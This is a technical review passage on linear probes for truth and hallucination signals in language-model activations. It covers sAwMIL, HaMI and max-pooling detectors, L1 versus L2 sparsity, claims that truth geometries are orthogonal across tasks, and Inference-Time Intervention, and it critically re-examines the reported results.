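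The labels apply to whole sentences, so it is unclear which tokens' activation vectors should carry them. "The city of Riga is in Latvia." is true, but nobody can say whether the label "true" belongs to the vector at "of" or the one at the full stop. Copying the label to every token doesn't work, because "The city of Riga is in Peru." has the same first six activation vectors. Those vectors would enter the training data once as true and once as false.

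Multiple-instance learning is a branch of machine learning for data of this kind. It treats a statement as a bag of instances, here one activation vector per token, and labels only the bag. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance, and negative otherwise. This removes the contradiction, because the Latvia sentence can be a positive bag even if its first six tokens are all negative.

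Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe called sAwMIL, short for "sparse-aware multiple-instance learning". It adapts Bunescu and Mooney's 2007 method for bags with few positive instances.

### Training sAwMIL on the Riga sentence

sAwMIL consists of three separate probes, for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Take the first of these, the is-true probe. True statements are its positive bags, and all other statements are negative bags. Training has three stages, each built on a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier that makes the gap between two classes as wide as possible. It aims for scores of at least +1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones, with a penalty for each shortfall.

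The first stage works on bags. It sets a condition for every token x of a negative bag, and only one condition for a positive bag B as a whole:

θ·x + β ≤ −1 for every token x of a negative bag

θ·x̄ + β ≥ (2 − |B|)/|B| for the average vector x̄ of a positive bag

The second right-hand side is the average label in a bag with one positive token (+1) and |B| − 1 negative tokens (−1 each). For the eight tokens of the Riga sentence, this average is (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75, so the eight scores must add up to at least −6.

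Suppose the training data also contain the Peru sentence. Because it is a negative bag, training pushes the score of each of its tokens down to −1 or lower. Six of its token vectors also occur in the Latvia sentence, where together they contribute −6 or less. The Latvia sentence's sum can then reach −6 only if "Latvia" and the full stop together score at least 0, for example +1 and −1. The contrast between the two sentences thus indicates which tokens are informative, without anyone having to mark them. In practice, the penalties allow some violations of these constraints, so the separation is less clean.

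The second stage labels each token separately. It scores all tokens of all true statements with the machine from the first stage and finds the threshold that only a fraction η of them exceed (the 1 − η quantile). The researcher sets η in advance, as a guess at what fraction of the tokens in a true statement carry the signal. A mask is 1 for tokens in the actualized part and 0 for the rest. A token is labeled positive only if its score exceeds the threshold and its mask is 1.

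For the Riga sentence, the mask is 0 for "The city of Riga is in" and 1 for "Latvia" and the full stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and "Riga" scores 0.5, "Latvia" 1.3, the full stop 0.6 and every other token about −1. "Latvia" and the full stop become positive, while "Riga" exceeds the threshold but is made negative by the mask. With a smaller η, the threshold might be 0.9, and only "Latvia" would remain positive. Because one threshold applies to all statements, some true statements may have no positive token. This is reasonable if the model never learned the fact, but it discards useful examples if the signal is only weak.

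In the third stage, the method drops the bags and fits an ordinary support vector machine to the individual tokens and their new labels. This gives one weight vector θ and a constant β, which can score any token. The trained probe doesn't need a mask, so it can run on text where the position of the claim is unknown. Only training requires the mask, and templates such as "The city of … is located in …" supply it automatically.

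The final weights are dense. A support vector machine minimises ‖θ‖²/2 plus the penalties, which is an L2 penalty on the weights, and its solution is a weighted sum of training vectors:

θ = Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 and the aᵢ are non-negative numbers, most of which can be zero. But each xᵢ is a full activation vector, so θ normally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of an eight-billion-parameter model. The success of sAwMIL therefore does not show how many coordinates carry the truth signal.

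### From three scores to a verdict

To combine the three probes, the method rescales each score to z_k = α_k g_k + β_k, where g_k is the probe's score, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the rescaled scores for "Latvia" are 3.0 for true, −2.0 for false and −2.4 for neither, the probabilities are 0.989, 0.007 and 0.004.

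These numbers look like degrees of confidence, but nothing so far guarantees that statements with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. The last step, conformal prediction, replaces the probabilities with a set of plausible labels. For each label y it computes how badly y fits:

s(y) = (1 − (p_y − highest other probability)) / 2

For the Riga sentence this gives about 0.009 for "true" and 0.99 for each of the other labels. The method computes the same quantity for the correct labels of held-out calibration statements, and keeps a label if more than about 10% of these calibration values are at least as large as the label's own value. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,398 calibration statements about cities have a value of 0.009 or more, and only 20 have a value of 0.99 or more. The method then keeps only "true", which becomes the verdict. If it keeps no labels or several, the probe abstains.

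The sets include the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration statements. That condition fails when a probe calibrated on statements about cities is applied to statements about medicines.

### Scores on complete statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They built three datasets, each with roughly 7,000 to 8,500 plain and negated statements, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and checked that the names did not exist.

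They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also works for three classes. A value of 1 means that every answer is right, and 0 is no better than chance. They evaluated each probe once on the last token and once on the whole statement. For the whole statement, probes trained on the last token scored every token, and the highest score decided the label. The most useful baseline combines three support vector machines with the same softmax, but trains them only on last tokens and omits the conformal step.

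These are averages over the models. The first three columns are for new statements from the training dataset, and the last three are for the two other datasets:

| Probe | Cities | Medicines | Words | Cities to others | Medicines to others | Words to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out, last token | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out, whole statement | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
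| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Last-token machines, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Last-token machines, whole statement | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

(The last-token average for cities covers 15 models, because the paper's table omits one.)

Much of sAwMIL's apparent lead comes from abstention. Its main scores leave out the statements on which it abstained, while the last-token machines are scored on every statement. When all statements count, sAwMIL scores slightly below the last-token machines on each of the three training datasets. It still leads by 0.02 to 0.04 in transfer, but the standard errors on the last-token machines' scores alone are about 0.02. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write that sAwMIL beat these machines in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. But their tables of last-token scores put the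 machines ahead on word meanings for nine of the 16 models, even when sAwMIL's abstentions are left out.

Difference-of-means probes did worse, averaging 0.68 on cities and about 0.4 on word meanings at the last token. They can return "neither" only through their own conformal step, which counts abstentions as "neither", and this often fails. With the base Llama-3-8B model, such a probe judged 66% of the statements about invented cities true and 17% false. This supports giving probes a third class, whichever tokens they use.

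sAwMIL has a clear advantage when the position of the claim is unknown. Over whole statements, the last-token machines lose about half of their score on cities and sAwMIL loses nothing. The cause is easy to see in the training data. A machine that has only ever seen full stops has no reason to give "The" or "city" a low score, and one stray high score is enough to change the verdict. Sadeghi and Becker saw a milder version of this when they scored every token with a last-token direction and took the maximum. In sAwMIL's training, by contrast, every token of "The city of Riga is in" is an explicit negative example.

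So the gain could come from choosing informative tokens among those that could carry the signal, or from training on incomplete fragments as negatives, which teaches the probe to give low scores where no claim has been completed. Training an ordinary support vector machine on last tokens plus the same fragments could separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include such a probe. It also doesn't include a version of sAwMIL without the mask, and the description of the method gives no value for η. The fragments may well account for most of the difference on whole statements, since the probe only has to learn that they never carry a truth signal.

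Selecting tokens also adds little on these datasets, because every template ends with the decisive word and the last token therefore always falls in the actualized part. sAwMIL's scores for the last token and for the whole statement agree to two decimals for nearly every model, which means that the signal it learned is fully readable at the end of these sentences. In training, the first stage assumes one positive token per statement, η fixes the share of positive tokens, and the mask excludes everything before the actualized part. A probe trained this way will respond at few tokens even if the model spreads the information widely, so the results don't show that the signal is confined to a few tokens.

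### Steering with the learned directions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. They gave the model the part before the claim is complete, "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation vector at its last token forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. Then they measured how the log-probability of the correct continuation changed, and did the same for a random sequence with the same number of tokens. The effect is the difference between the two:

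β₃ = (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the correct continuation) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random one)

Suppose the forward shift raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.4 and the backward shift lowers it by 0.5, while the log-probability of the random continuation changes by +0.1 and −0.1. Then β₃ = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Subtracting the 0.2 removes any change that affects all words equally. To compare models, they divided β₃ by the residual standard deviation, took the absolute value and pooled the results over all 48 combinations of model and dataset.

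One of the probes in this comparison is TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses the last token and fits one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence is negated. At the larger of two step sizes the results were:

| Direction | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant combinations, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 |
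| Last-token machine, is-true | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 |
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 |

sAwMIL and TTPD are practically tied, so a direction from a fixed token can steer about as well as one from selected tokens. The weak result for difference of means is surprising, because in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on LLaMA-2-13B that direction had a far larger effect than logistic regression. The two experiments intervene at different points, however. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations inside a completed statement and looked at the model's verdict on it. Here the shift comes at "in", where the statement has no truth value yet, and the outcome is the next word.

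Because the control is a random sequence, a direction could also produce the effect without any connection to truth. For example, a direction that made all country names more likely would raise the probability of "Latvia" relative to that of the random sequence. A wrong but plausible country would be a stricter control. A direction that made correct answers less likely would also increase the pooled effect, because the pooled effect uses absolute values.

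### When the maximum beats the mean

On longer texts, whether to select tokens or average over them depends on how the signal is spread across the tokens. For example, suppose a fixed direction gives each of n = 100 tokens a score, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and some of the scores are higher in a false reply.

In the first case, one token's score rises by 5 and the rest stay the same. The mean of the 100 scores then rises by 5/100 = 0.05. Its standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the shift is only half a standard error, too small to detect reliably. The maximum shows the shift much more clearly, because the highest of 100 pure noise scores is about 2.5 on average, while the shifted token typically scores 5.

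If every token's score now rises by 0.5, the mean also rises by 0.5. That is five standard errors, enough to separate the two kinds of reply almost perfectly. The maximum also rises by 0.5, from about 2.5 to 3.0, but the highest noise score varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the two kinds overlap a good deal.

A compromise is to average the highest few scores. In approximate AUROCs, with the highest 11 scores as the compromise:

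| Rule | One token raised by 5 | All 100 raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.64 | above 0.99 |
| Mean of the highest 11 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.80 |

If s tokens rise by δ, the mean shifts by sδ/√n standard errors. With δ = 5 and n = 100, seven informative tokens shift the mean by 3.5 standard errors and raise its AUROC to about 0.99. The maximum is also nearly perfect in this case, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters. If the reply has 1,000 tokens and still only one is informative, the shift of the mean falls to 0.16 standard errors, while the highest noise score grows only to about 3.2.

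Real tokens don't have independent noise. If the scores of every pair of tokens have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is 0.33 instead of 0.1, and the shift of 0.5 at every token is 1.5 standard errors instead of five. The calculation also treats the probe's direction as fixed, but training can lower the noise at uninformative tokens, as sAwMIL's negative fragments do, which makes taking the maximum safer.

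### Selecting tokens in free-form replies

Open questions are a fairer test of token selection because the position of the answer varies between replies. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) applies multiple-instance learning to whole replies. Its detector, HaMI, reverses the labels by treating an incorrect reply as the positive bag, on the assumption that only a few of the reply's tokens contain the error. HaMI needs no mask, so nobody has to mark the answer, even for training.

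A small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units gives every token a hallucination score. HaMI then averages the k highest scores in the reply, where l is the reply's length in tokens:

k = ⌊0.1 × l⌋ + 1

The network selects one token from a reply of eight tokens, two from a reply of 15 and 11 from a reply of 100. Training raises the average score of the selected tokens for incorrect replies and lowers it for correct ones. In a correct reply, the selected tokens are those that look most like errors, so the network learns from the hardest negatives. A second term in the loss penalises large jumps between the scores of neighbouring tokens.

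As an optional step, HaMI also multiplies every activation vector of a reply by 1 + λP, where P measures the model's certainty or uncertainty. In the default version, P is the share of sampled answers to the same question that have the same meaning as the given one. This adds information from outside the activations, but it requires generating the extra answers and having another model compare them. Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical BioASQ) with models of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, and report that it significantly outperforms earlier detectors.

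Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, reran HaMI on the same four datasets and compared it with a simpler design from 2014. Their network first computes 256 learned features for every token, then takes the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and finally adds up the maxima with learned weights:

u_i = ReLU(Wᵀh_i),  v_j = max_i u_ij,  score = w·v

Each feature can take its maximum at a different token. One might respond to a doubtful name and another to a doubtful date, and the final score uses both. HaMI scores each token separately, so it cannot combine features from different tokens this way.

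The table gives AUROCs for these detectors, for a version that uses the mean instead of the maximum, and for a probe on the last token. The short-answer scores are averages over the four datasets. The long answers are replies of up to 1,024 tokens to prompts from LongFact, a collection of requests for detailed factual answers.

| Detector | Short, 8B | Short, 12B | Short, 70B | Long, 8B | Long, 12B | Long, 70B |
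|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| HaMI without sampling | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI with sampling | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

On short answers, HaMI's token selection alone does not account for its success. Without the sampled answers, HaMI scores below a plain mean of learned features for all three models. Sampling adds 0.05 for the smallest model but only 0.01 for the largest. Fujikawa and Sato conclude that a detector can be competitive without sampling. Their network scores 2,500 to 5,300 replies per second on one graphics processor once the activations are available, whereas HaMI with sampling scores fewer than one.

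Taking the maximum beats taking the mean in all 12 combinations of model and short-answer dataset, though only by about 0.02 on average. This is the cleanest comparison of the two rules because the two networks are otherwise identical. The test replies average between 6 and 35 tokens, so taking the mean would not badly dilute the signal from one informative token. For the 70-billion-parameter model, even the last-token probe scores within 0.011 of the best detector and beats both versions of HaMI. Attention seems to have carried most of the useful information to the end of these short replies.

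Long replies are harder to classify with a probe at a fixed token. All four detectors that use the whole reply beat the last-token probe for every model, and the maximum beats it by 0.07 to 0.18. The calculation above suggests that the maximum's lead over the mean should also grow with reply length. When the limit on reply length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, that lead grew from 0.08 to 0.12 for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.03 to 0.05 for the largest model, but stayed at about 0.01 for the smallest. The prompts and the share of incorrect replies also changed, so length may not be the cause. The two larger models gave only 69 and 35 incorrect replies for training at the higher limit. Another language model labelled all the long replies from its own knowledge, without reference answers.

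Fujikawa and Sato also offer a theoretical reason for preferring the maximum. If s of a reply's T tokens activate a feature, averaging multiplies the training gradient by about s/T, and the squared gradient is larger under the maximum by a factor of order (T/s)². For one informative token out of 20, (T/s)² is 400. But the theorem assumes that the feature is exactly zero at all other tokens, which rules out the main risk of using the maximum, that it picks up noise from those tokens.

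The same assumption makes the small gap between the mean and the maximum hard to interpret. If a learned feature is zero at uninformative tokens, averaging only scales the signal down, and later weights can scale it back up. A good score for the mean therefore doesn't prove that the signal is spread over many tokens. The maximum could also score higher when the signal is present at many tokens but strongest at one.

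Fujikawa and Sato also tried taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over the tokens before computing any features. The maximum then did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations. On TriviaQA with the largest model, its AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.937 when the features were computed first. The mean's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Averaging gives the same result before or after a rotation of the activation vectors, but a maximum taken coordinate by coordinate depends on the axes. If the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, there is no particular reason for the highest value of a single coordinate to indicate an error, whereas a learned feature can combine all the coordinates into a direction that does indicate one.

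## What L1 and L2 penalties reveal about a truth signal

sAwMIL and HaMI choose among tokens, but they can use every coordinate of the tokens they choose. To find out how many coordinates a probe needs, researchers usually change the penalty on its weights. They fit one probe with an L2 penalty and one with an L1 penalty to the same activation vectors, then compare their accuracy and look at which coordinates the L1 probe keeps.

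### Why L1 produces zeros

Let y be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ₂/2) Σ wⱼ²

and with an L1 penalty it minimises

(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ₁ Σ |wⱼ|

The first term in both is the average loss over N examples. An example with a score of magnitude 3 contributes 0.05 if the sign is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty, and researchers usually choose them by trying several values on held-out data.

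L1 and L2 differ in how they penalize small weights. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.00005 × λ₂ to the penalty under L2 and 0.01 × λ₁ under L1. Because L2 barely penalizes small weights, any coordinate with some relation to the labels gets a little weight, even if the relation is accidental. The L1 penalty grows by λ₁ per unit of weight from the start, so a coordinate's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the average loss by more than λ₁ per unit of weight.

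*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) gives exact formulas for a simpler case, where the loss is squared error and the coordinates are uncorrelated. L1 subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight, stopping at zero, while L2 divides every weight by the same number. Suppose the weights without a penalty are 3, 0.8 and −0.4. If L1 subtracts 1, they become 2, 0 and 0. If L2 divides by 2, they become 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2.

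### Two coordinates with the same signal

Suppose that two coordinates always have the same value, and that the best probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The scores are the same however the probe divides that total. The L2 penalty is λ₂ for the weights (1, 1) and 2λ₂ for (2, 0), so L2 splits the weight equally. The L1 penalty is 2λ₁ for (1, 1), for (2, 0) and for every split in between. Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty, such as L2, gives identical coordinates identical weights, while under L1 all these splits are equally good.

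A small difference between the coordinates breaks the tie under L1. If the second coordinate is always 0.99 times the first, the L1 penalty is 2λ₁ using only the first coordinate and 2.02λ₁ using only the second, so L1 puts all the weight on the first. L2 still splits the weight almost evenly, with 1.01 on the first and 1.00 on the second.

Real coordinates also have noise of their own, which gives a probe a reason to use both, since averaging them cancels some of it. Whether L1 still drops one depends on how similar they are. Take half the mean squared error as the loss and standardise all variables. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two coordinates' correlations with the label, with c₁ the larger, and let ρ be their correlation with each other. The second coordinate gets a weight of exactly zero if

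c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ₁)

With ρ = 0.999, c₁ = 0.6 and λ₁ = 0.1, a gap of 0.0005 is enough for the probe to drop one of the two coordinates. In a sample of 1,000 examples, two equally informative coordinates typically differ by about 0.0014 by chance, so the probe would drop one of them, at random, in about seven samples out of ten. With ρ = 0.9 and the same penalty, it would almost always keep both. But if λ₁ rises to 0.5 while ρ stays at 0.9, the choice becomes arbitrary again, and the probe would drop one in about half of all samples. A probe that keeps only a few coordinates out of thousands usually has a strong penalty.

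Repeating the fit on many random subsamples doesn't fully solve the problem. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) cites a proof by Faletto and Bien about two highly correlated, equally relevant variables and a third, less relevant one. As the sample grows, each of the two better variables appears in about half of the fits and the weaker one in nearly all of them. Ranking variables by how often L1 selects them would therefore put the weakest first. Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, so that near-copies get similar weights while useless coordinates can still get zero.

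### Few examples and rotated axes

The number of coordinates an L1 probe uses also depends on the amount of training data. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that for continuous data, an L1 fit has at most as many non-zero weights as training examples. This holds for logistic regression too. With 300 labelled answers and 4,096 coordinates, the probe can use at most 7.3% of the coordinates, however widely the model spreads the signal.

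Tibshirani also shows that the solution is unique with probability one, so repeating the fit on the same data should return the same coordinates. This can make the selection look more trustworthy than it is, because the arbitrariness appears only when the training examples change.

Rotating the activation space changes the scores of a probe fitted with an L1 penalty, but not those of a probe fitted with an L2 penalty. A rotation R preserves the sum of squared weights, so if an L2 fit on the original activations gives the probe w, a fit on the rotated activations gives Rw, which produces the same scores. Rotation changes the sum of absolute weights, so an L1 fit on the rotated activations gives a different probe. Rotating the direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 to (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, reduces the sum from 2 to 1. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the L1 penalty is about 60 times as large for a direction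 spread evenly over all coordinates as for a direction of the same length along one axis.

This dependence on the axes can be an advantage. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out that a rotation-invariant method does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot benefit from the signal being in only a few coordinates. According to *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023), the number of examples that L1 logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant coordinates. With L2, it grows at least linearly with that number in the worst case. So if truth lines up with a few coordinates, an L1 probe should beat an L2 probe when training examples are scarce, and a random rotation should remove that advantage.

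### Accuracy as a function of the number of coordinates

A researcher can also fix the number of coordinates directly instead of adjusting a penalty. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with k-sparse probes, linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. Trying every set of k neurons is infeasible except in tiny cases, so for larger k they started with the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with smaller and smaller k, from 256 down to 1.

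"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations, but not the truth of statements. Some features could be detected from a single neuron. For example, one neuron was active almost exclusively on French text. Detecting the phrase "social security" took three neurons. Each responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from other phrases almost perfectly.

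These neurons were inside feed-forward layers, where the axes have a special role. Gurnee and colleagues checked this for two-word phrases and found that the best single neurons predicted the phrases better than the best single directions in a random basis. They saw no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, apart from quirks of the optimiser.

A plot of accuracy against k is easy to misread. Take the earlier example of a signal that is equally strong in all 4,096 coordinates, with independent noise in each. A probe on any k of them has the following accuracy:

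| Coordinates allowed (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 69% | 84% | 97.7% | above 99.9% |

The curve is nearly flat after 64 coordinates, even though the signal is as dense as it can be. The left end is more informative, because if one coordinate reached 95%, the signal could not be spread this evenly.

Poor accuracy at k = 1 can also have more than one cause. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the feature "is an athlete", which a model might represent with separate neurons for different sports. Similarly, a truth probe may need many coordinates because one signal is spread across them, or because the probe combines several narrower signals.

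### Seven tasks, seven probes

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) uses both penalties to study whether truth probes for different tasks rely on the same information. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini answered questions from seven datasets, and another language model judged each answer against the reference. Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA contain general questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD contain questions with a source text, and BioASQ covers biology. SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has harder word problems.

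The probes read either the stop token, which marks the end of the reply, or the token before it, at either the last layer or a layer three quarters of the way through the model. The main results are for Qwen's stop token at layer 28, its last layer, where an activation vector has 3,584 coordinates. The other combinations gave similar results.

L1 probes matched L2 probes in AUROC on the task they were trained on. Transfer to other tasks was much worse, except that probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked fairly well on one another's questions. The biology and mathematics probes did not transfer well.

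Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes themselves. The cosine similarity between the L2 weight vectors was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Probes also transferred better between tasks with more similar weights. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. For the L1 probes, they compared supports, the sets of coordinates with non-zero weights. The supports overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but by more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ.

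They conclude that language models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". A plot of the activation vectors supports this, since the vectors cluster by task more than by whether the answer is right.

### Attempts to combine the tasks

Because a single dataset may be too narrow to reveal a shared signal, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task they left out, this probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task.

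They also tested whether the missing direction was a combination of the other six, w = α₁w₁ + … + α₆w₆. They fitted only the six multipliers and the constant on data from the target task. The resulting probe still performed worse than an ordinary probe for that task.

A more flexible design, with 16 small neural networks and a gating layer that selected which ones to use for each input, did not help either. When trained on the other six tasks, it did about as well as a linear probe trained on the same data. It did worse than a linear probe trained on the target task, even when Azizian and colleagues chose its settings using results on that task.

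Training one linear probe on all seven tasks worked much better, nearly matching the seven specialised probes. Summing the weights of the seven separate probes worked about equally well. The sum's performance fits a shared direction as well as it fits seven perpendicular ones, because directions interfere destructively only if they point in opposing ways. If all seven probes were identical, their sum would rank answers exactly as each of them does. Azizian and colleagues, however, take the result as further evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, on the grounds that overlapping directions would interfere with one another.

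Finally, they tried to make the transferred probes safer by raising the score an answer needs to pass as correct, aiming to let through at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. Recall is the share of correct answers that pass.

| Threshold | Wrong answers passed, mean | Wrong answers passed, 80th percentile | Recall, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal prediction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
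| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Only the last method stayed below 30% even at the 80th percentile, and it rejected three quarters of the correct answers. A threshold can make a probe stricter, but it can't correct a poor ranking of the answers.

### From disjoint coordinates to different signals

The failure to transfer is a solid result that matters to anyone who wants to use such a probe. The L1 supports are weak evidence for the further claim that the model represents truth differently in each task.

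The inference assumes that L1 selects the coordinates that carry the signal. But when two coordinates are nearly identical, L1 can give them weights (2, 0) on one sample of training data and (0, 2) on another. The two probes share no coordinates, so they are perpendicular, yet they give every answer nearly the same score. Low overlap between tasks could therefore come from arbitrary choices among correlated coordinates.

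What an overlap figure means also depends on how much overlap chance would produce. Azizian and colleagues don't give their formula for overlap. If they divide the number of shared coordinates by the number that either probe uses (the Jaccard index), then two random sets that each cover 26% of the coordinates would overlap by about 15%. If each set covered only 2%, chance overlap would be about 1%, so an overlap of 15% would be a strong sign of shared structure.

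The most useful control would be to fit the L1 probe twice on the same task, with different training examples. An overlap of 15% between TriviaQA and GSM8K would be strong evidence that the tasks differ if two TriviaQA probes overlapped by 90%, but weak evidence if they overlapped by 20%. Azizian and colleagues average their results over five runs, but they do not report the overlap between runs on the same task.

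Other researchers have run this control on feed-forward neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the L1 method that *H-Neurons* (2025) used to select neurons associated with hallucination. The neurons selected in repeated fits on one dataset overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69, compared with 0 to 0.29 between datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found an average of 0.47 for refits that differed only in the random seed. So much of the mismatch between tasks, though probably not all of it, can arise within a single task. The residual stream could behave differently, since its axes are less meaningful and near-copies may be more or less common there.

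In Azizian and colleagues' results, the supports overlap most for TriviaQA and NQ, where transfer is also good. Random selection alone would not produce that pattern, but it could arise if similar questions produce similar correlations among the coordinates, so that L1 chooses among nearly equivalent coordinates in the same way.

The L2 probes avoid arbitrary selection, but their cosines need a baseline too. Two directions for the same concept can have a cosine below 0.5 if each is estimated from only a few examples, as in the story experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues. "Orthogonal" is also a strong word for values below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

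Two probes can be perpendicular, even when perfectly estimated, although the model represents truth along a single direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, truth lay along the first axis, but logistic regression found (1, −1) because that direction cancels fame. Suppose a second task has the same truth vector, but the length of the answer adds (2, −2) or (−2, 2). Logistic regression now finds (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the first probe, and the first probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.75 on the second task. Comparing differences of class means would be less vulnerable to this problem, as would using a measure such as Mahalanobis similarity, which accounts for the variation of the activations.

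This objection also applies to the failed combinations of six probes, because those probes may lack the correction that the seventh task needs. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with separate truth signals, but also with a shared signal mixed with distractions that differ between tasks.

### What equal accuracy does show

The match between L1 and L2 probes supports only the claim that a few coordinates suffice. If an L1 probe that ignores most coordinates of the activation vector has the same AUROC as a dense probe, then the ignored coordinates add nothing that a linear probe needs for that task, though they may still carry the signal. Azizian and colleagues tuned λ₁ on validation data, which could select a penalty weak enough for the L1 probe to keep nearly every coordinate. A tie with L2 would then be unsurprising, so the number of coordinates the probe keeps matters as much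 as its AUROC.

Equal accuracy is also no evidence that truth lines up with the axes, because L1 mainly outperforms L2 when the signal lies along a few coordinates and examples are scarce. With plenty of examples, both probes may do well whether or not the signal is aligned this way. It would be more informative to repeat the comparison with small training sets, before and after randomly rotating the activations.

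To test whether the truth signal is found only in the selected coordinates, remove them and fit a new probe on the rest. Gurnee and colleagues recommend doing this repeatedly, because a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in its training data. In the example with 4,096 equally informative coordinates, a researcher could remove 64 at a time and find 64 equally accurate probes.

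## Claims that a few neurons or attention heads carry truth

Neurons and attention heads are natural units to count, unlike coordinates of the residual stream. Several groups have reported that very few of these units carry truth, such as 48 of the 1,024 attention heads in one model and about nine of roughly 459,000 neurons in another. Some groups only predicted truth from the chosen units, while others also altered the units and observed how the model's answers changed.

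### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, studied LLaMA-7B, which has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. They joined each TruthfulQA question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the 128 numbers that each head produced at the last token. They fitted a linear probe to each head's numbers. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of new pairs correctly.

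A single probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads reached 84.4%, only about one percentage point more than the best head alone. Combining two heads as good as the best one would have given about 91% if their noise were independent, so the heads seem to carry largely the same information. But overfitting may have hidden some of the gain from combining heads, because the joint probe had 131,072 weights and fewer than 5,000 training examples.

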